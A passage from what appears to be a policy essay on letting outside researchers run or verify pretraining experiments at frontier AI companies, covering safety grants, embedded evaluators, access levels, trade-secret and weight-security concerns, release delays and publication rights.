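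Private grants are easier to apply for but don't always cover pretraining. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits and up to six months of access and support for safety research on Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Applicants had to submit a one-page summary by 25 September (*Safety Research Grants*). At the median rental price, $50,000 would buy about 15,000 H100-hours, almost enough for one arm of *Deep Ignorance*, but the credits can't be spent on pretraining.

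They could still help researchers prepare a pretraining experiment. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests work on classifiers that find hazardous training data. A team could fine-tune a model on text that had passed such a classifier and measure how much hazardous knowledge the model gained. If the classifier had let hazardous text through, the team would find out before anyone paid to pretrain with it.

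### Evaluators inside companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These pledges don't open pretraining to outside experiments, because evaluators examine a model the company has already built, and finding out how it would have turned out with different training requires training another model.

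*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. At the highest, they can inspect the model's internal activity, fine-tune the model and receive comprehensive information about it, but they can't change its pretraining. Most evaluators get far less access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

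Embedded evaluators could still make an outside experiment more credible. If a company ran an outsider's two-arm training experiment, somebody would have to confirm that the arms differed only in the intervention, that the filter had run on the text actually used for training, and that the company had reported every planned test. An evaluator with access to the logs could do this without revealing the company's training recipe.

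### Objections and replies

A company's data mix and training methods are trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can reveal details of its architecture, and that people who work with several companies may carry knowledge between them. They recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and access only to what each person needs. An experimenter may need less access than an evaluator, because a team that sends a company a filter and a set of tests only needs to get back the two models' scores. But the team then can't check the data for mistakes, such as the old cached file that put test questions into Marin's training data.

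Theft of the weights is mainly a concern if they leave the company, and outsiders can do a good deal of analysis through a controlled interface without receiving them. Groups that want more access will have to earn trust, and it isn't obvious how. O'Brien wonders whether outside organizations should get a security certification such as SOC 2, and whether signing with a European data center is riskier than signing with an American one. *Let's have more partial insiders* concedes that a complicated boundary between insiders and outsiders makes security harder, but says that companies already seem to restrict what their own employees can see.

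Some experiments produce material that would be dangerous to publish. The filtering and poisoning studies report their findings but omit the most sensitive material, so readers can't repeat the whole experiment. A frontier-scale test of filtering would be harder to handle, because the model trained on unfiltered data would have the knowledge that the company wanted to remove. The company would probably have to keep that model on its own servers and let outsiders test it through a monitored interface.

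Companies also worry about delay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long evaluations take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms. *Attaching requirements to model releases* argues that anything a company must finish before a release will be rushed and done badly. Experiments don't have to delay a release, since the company can train the extra arm afterwards and at a smaller size. Adding outside data to the main run is riskier because a mistake could damage the product. Bordt and Pawelczyk's results are somewhat reassuring, but their largest model had only 2.7 billion parameters.

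Charnock and colleagues argue that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of deeper access may outweigh these costs. That seems optimistic for experiments, because a company that allows a week of testing hasn't shown that it would pay to train a second model.

Outsiders also object that a company that trains both arms controls the results, and could delay or bury a finding that made its product look unsafe. *Let's have more partial insiders* advises researchers to be very reluctant to give up publication rights, and not to stop criticizing companies in the hope of gaining access. Marin avoids the problem by making the hypothesis and the logs public from the start. A closed company would be very unlikely to publish its logs, but it could let the outside team publish the hypothesis, the tests and a date for the results before training begins. Everyone would then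 know if the results were missing after that date.
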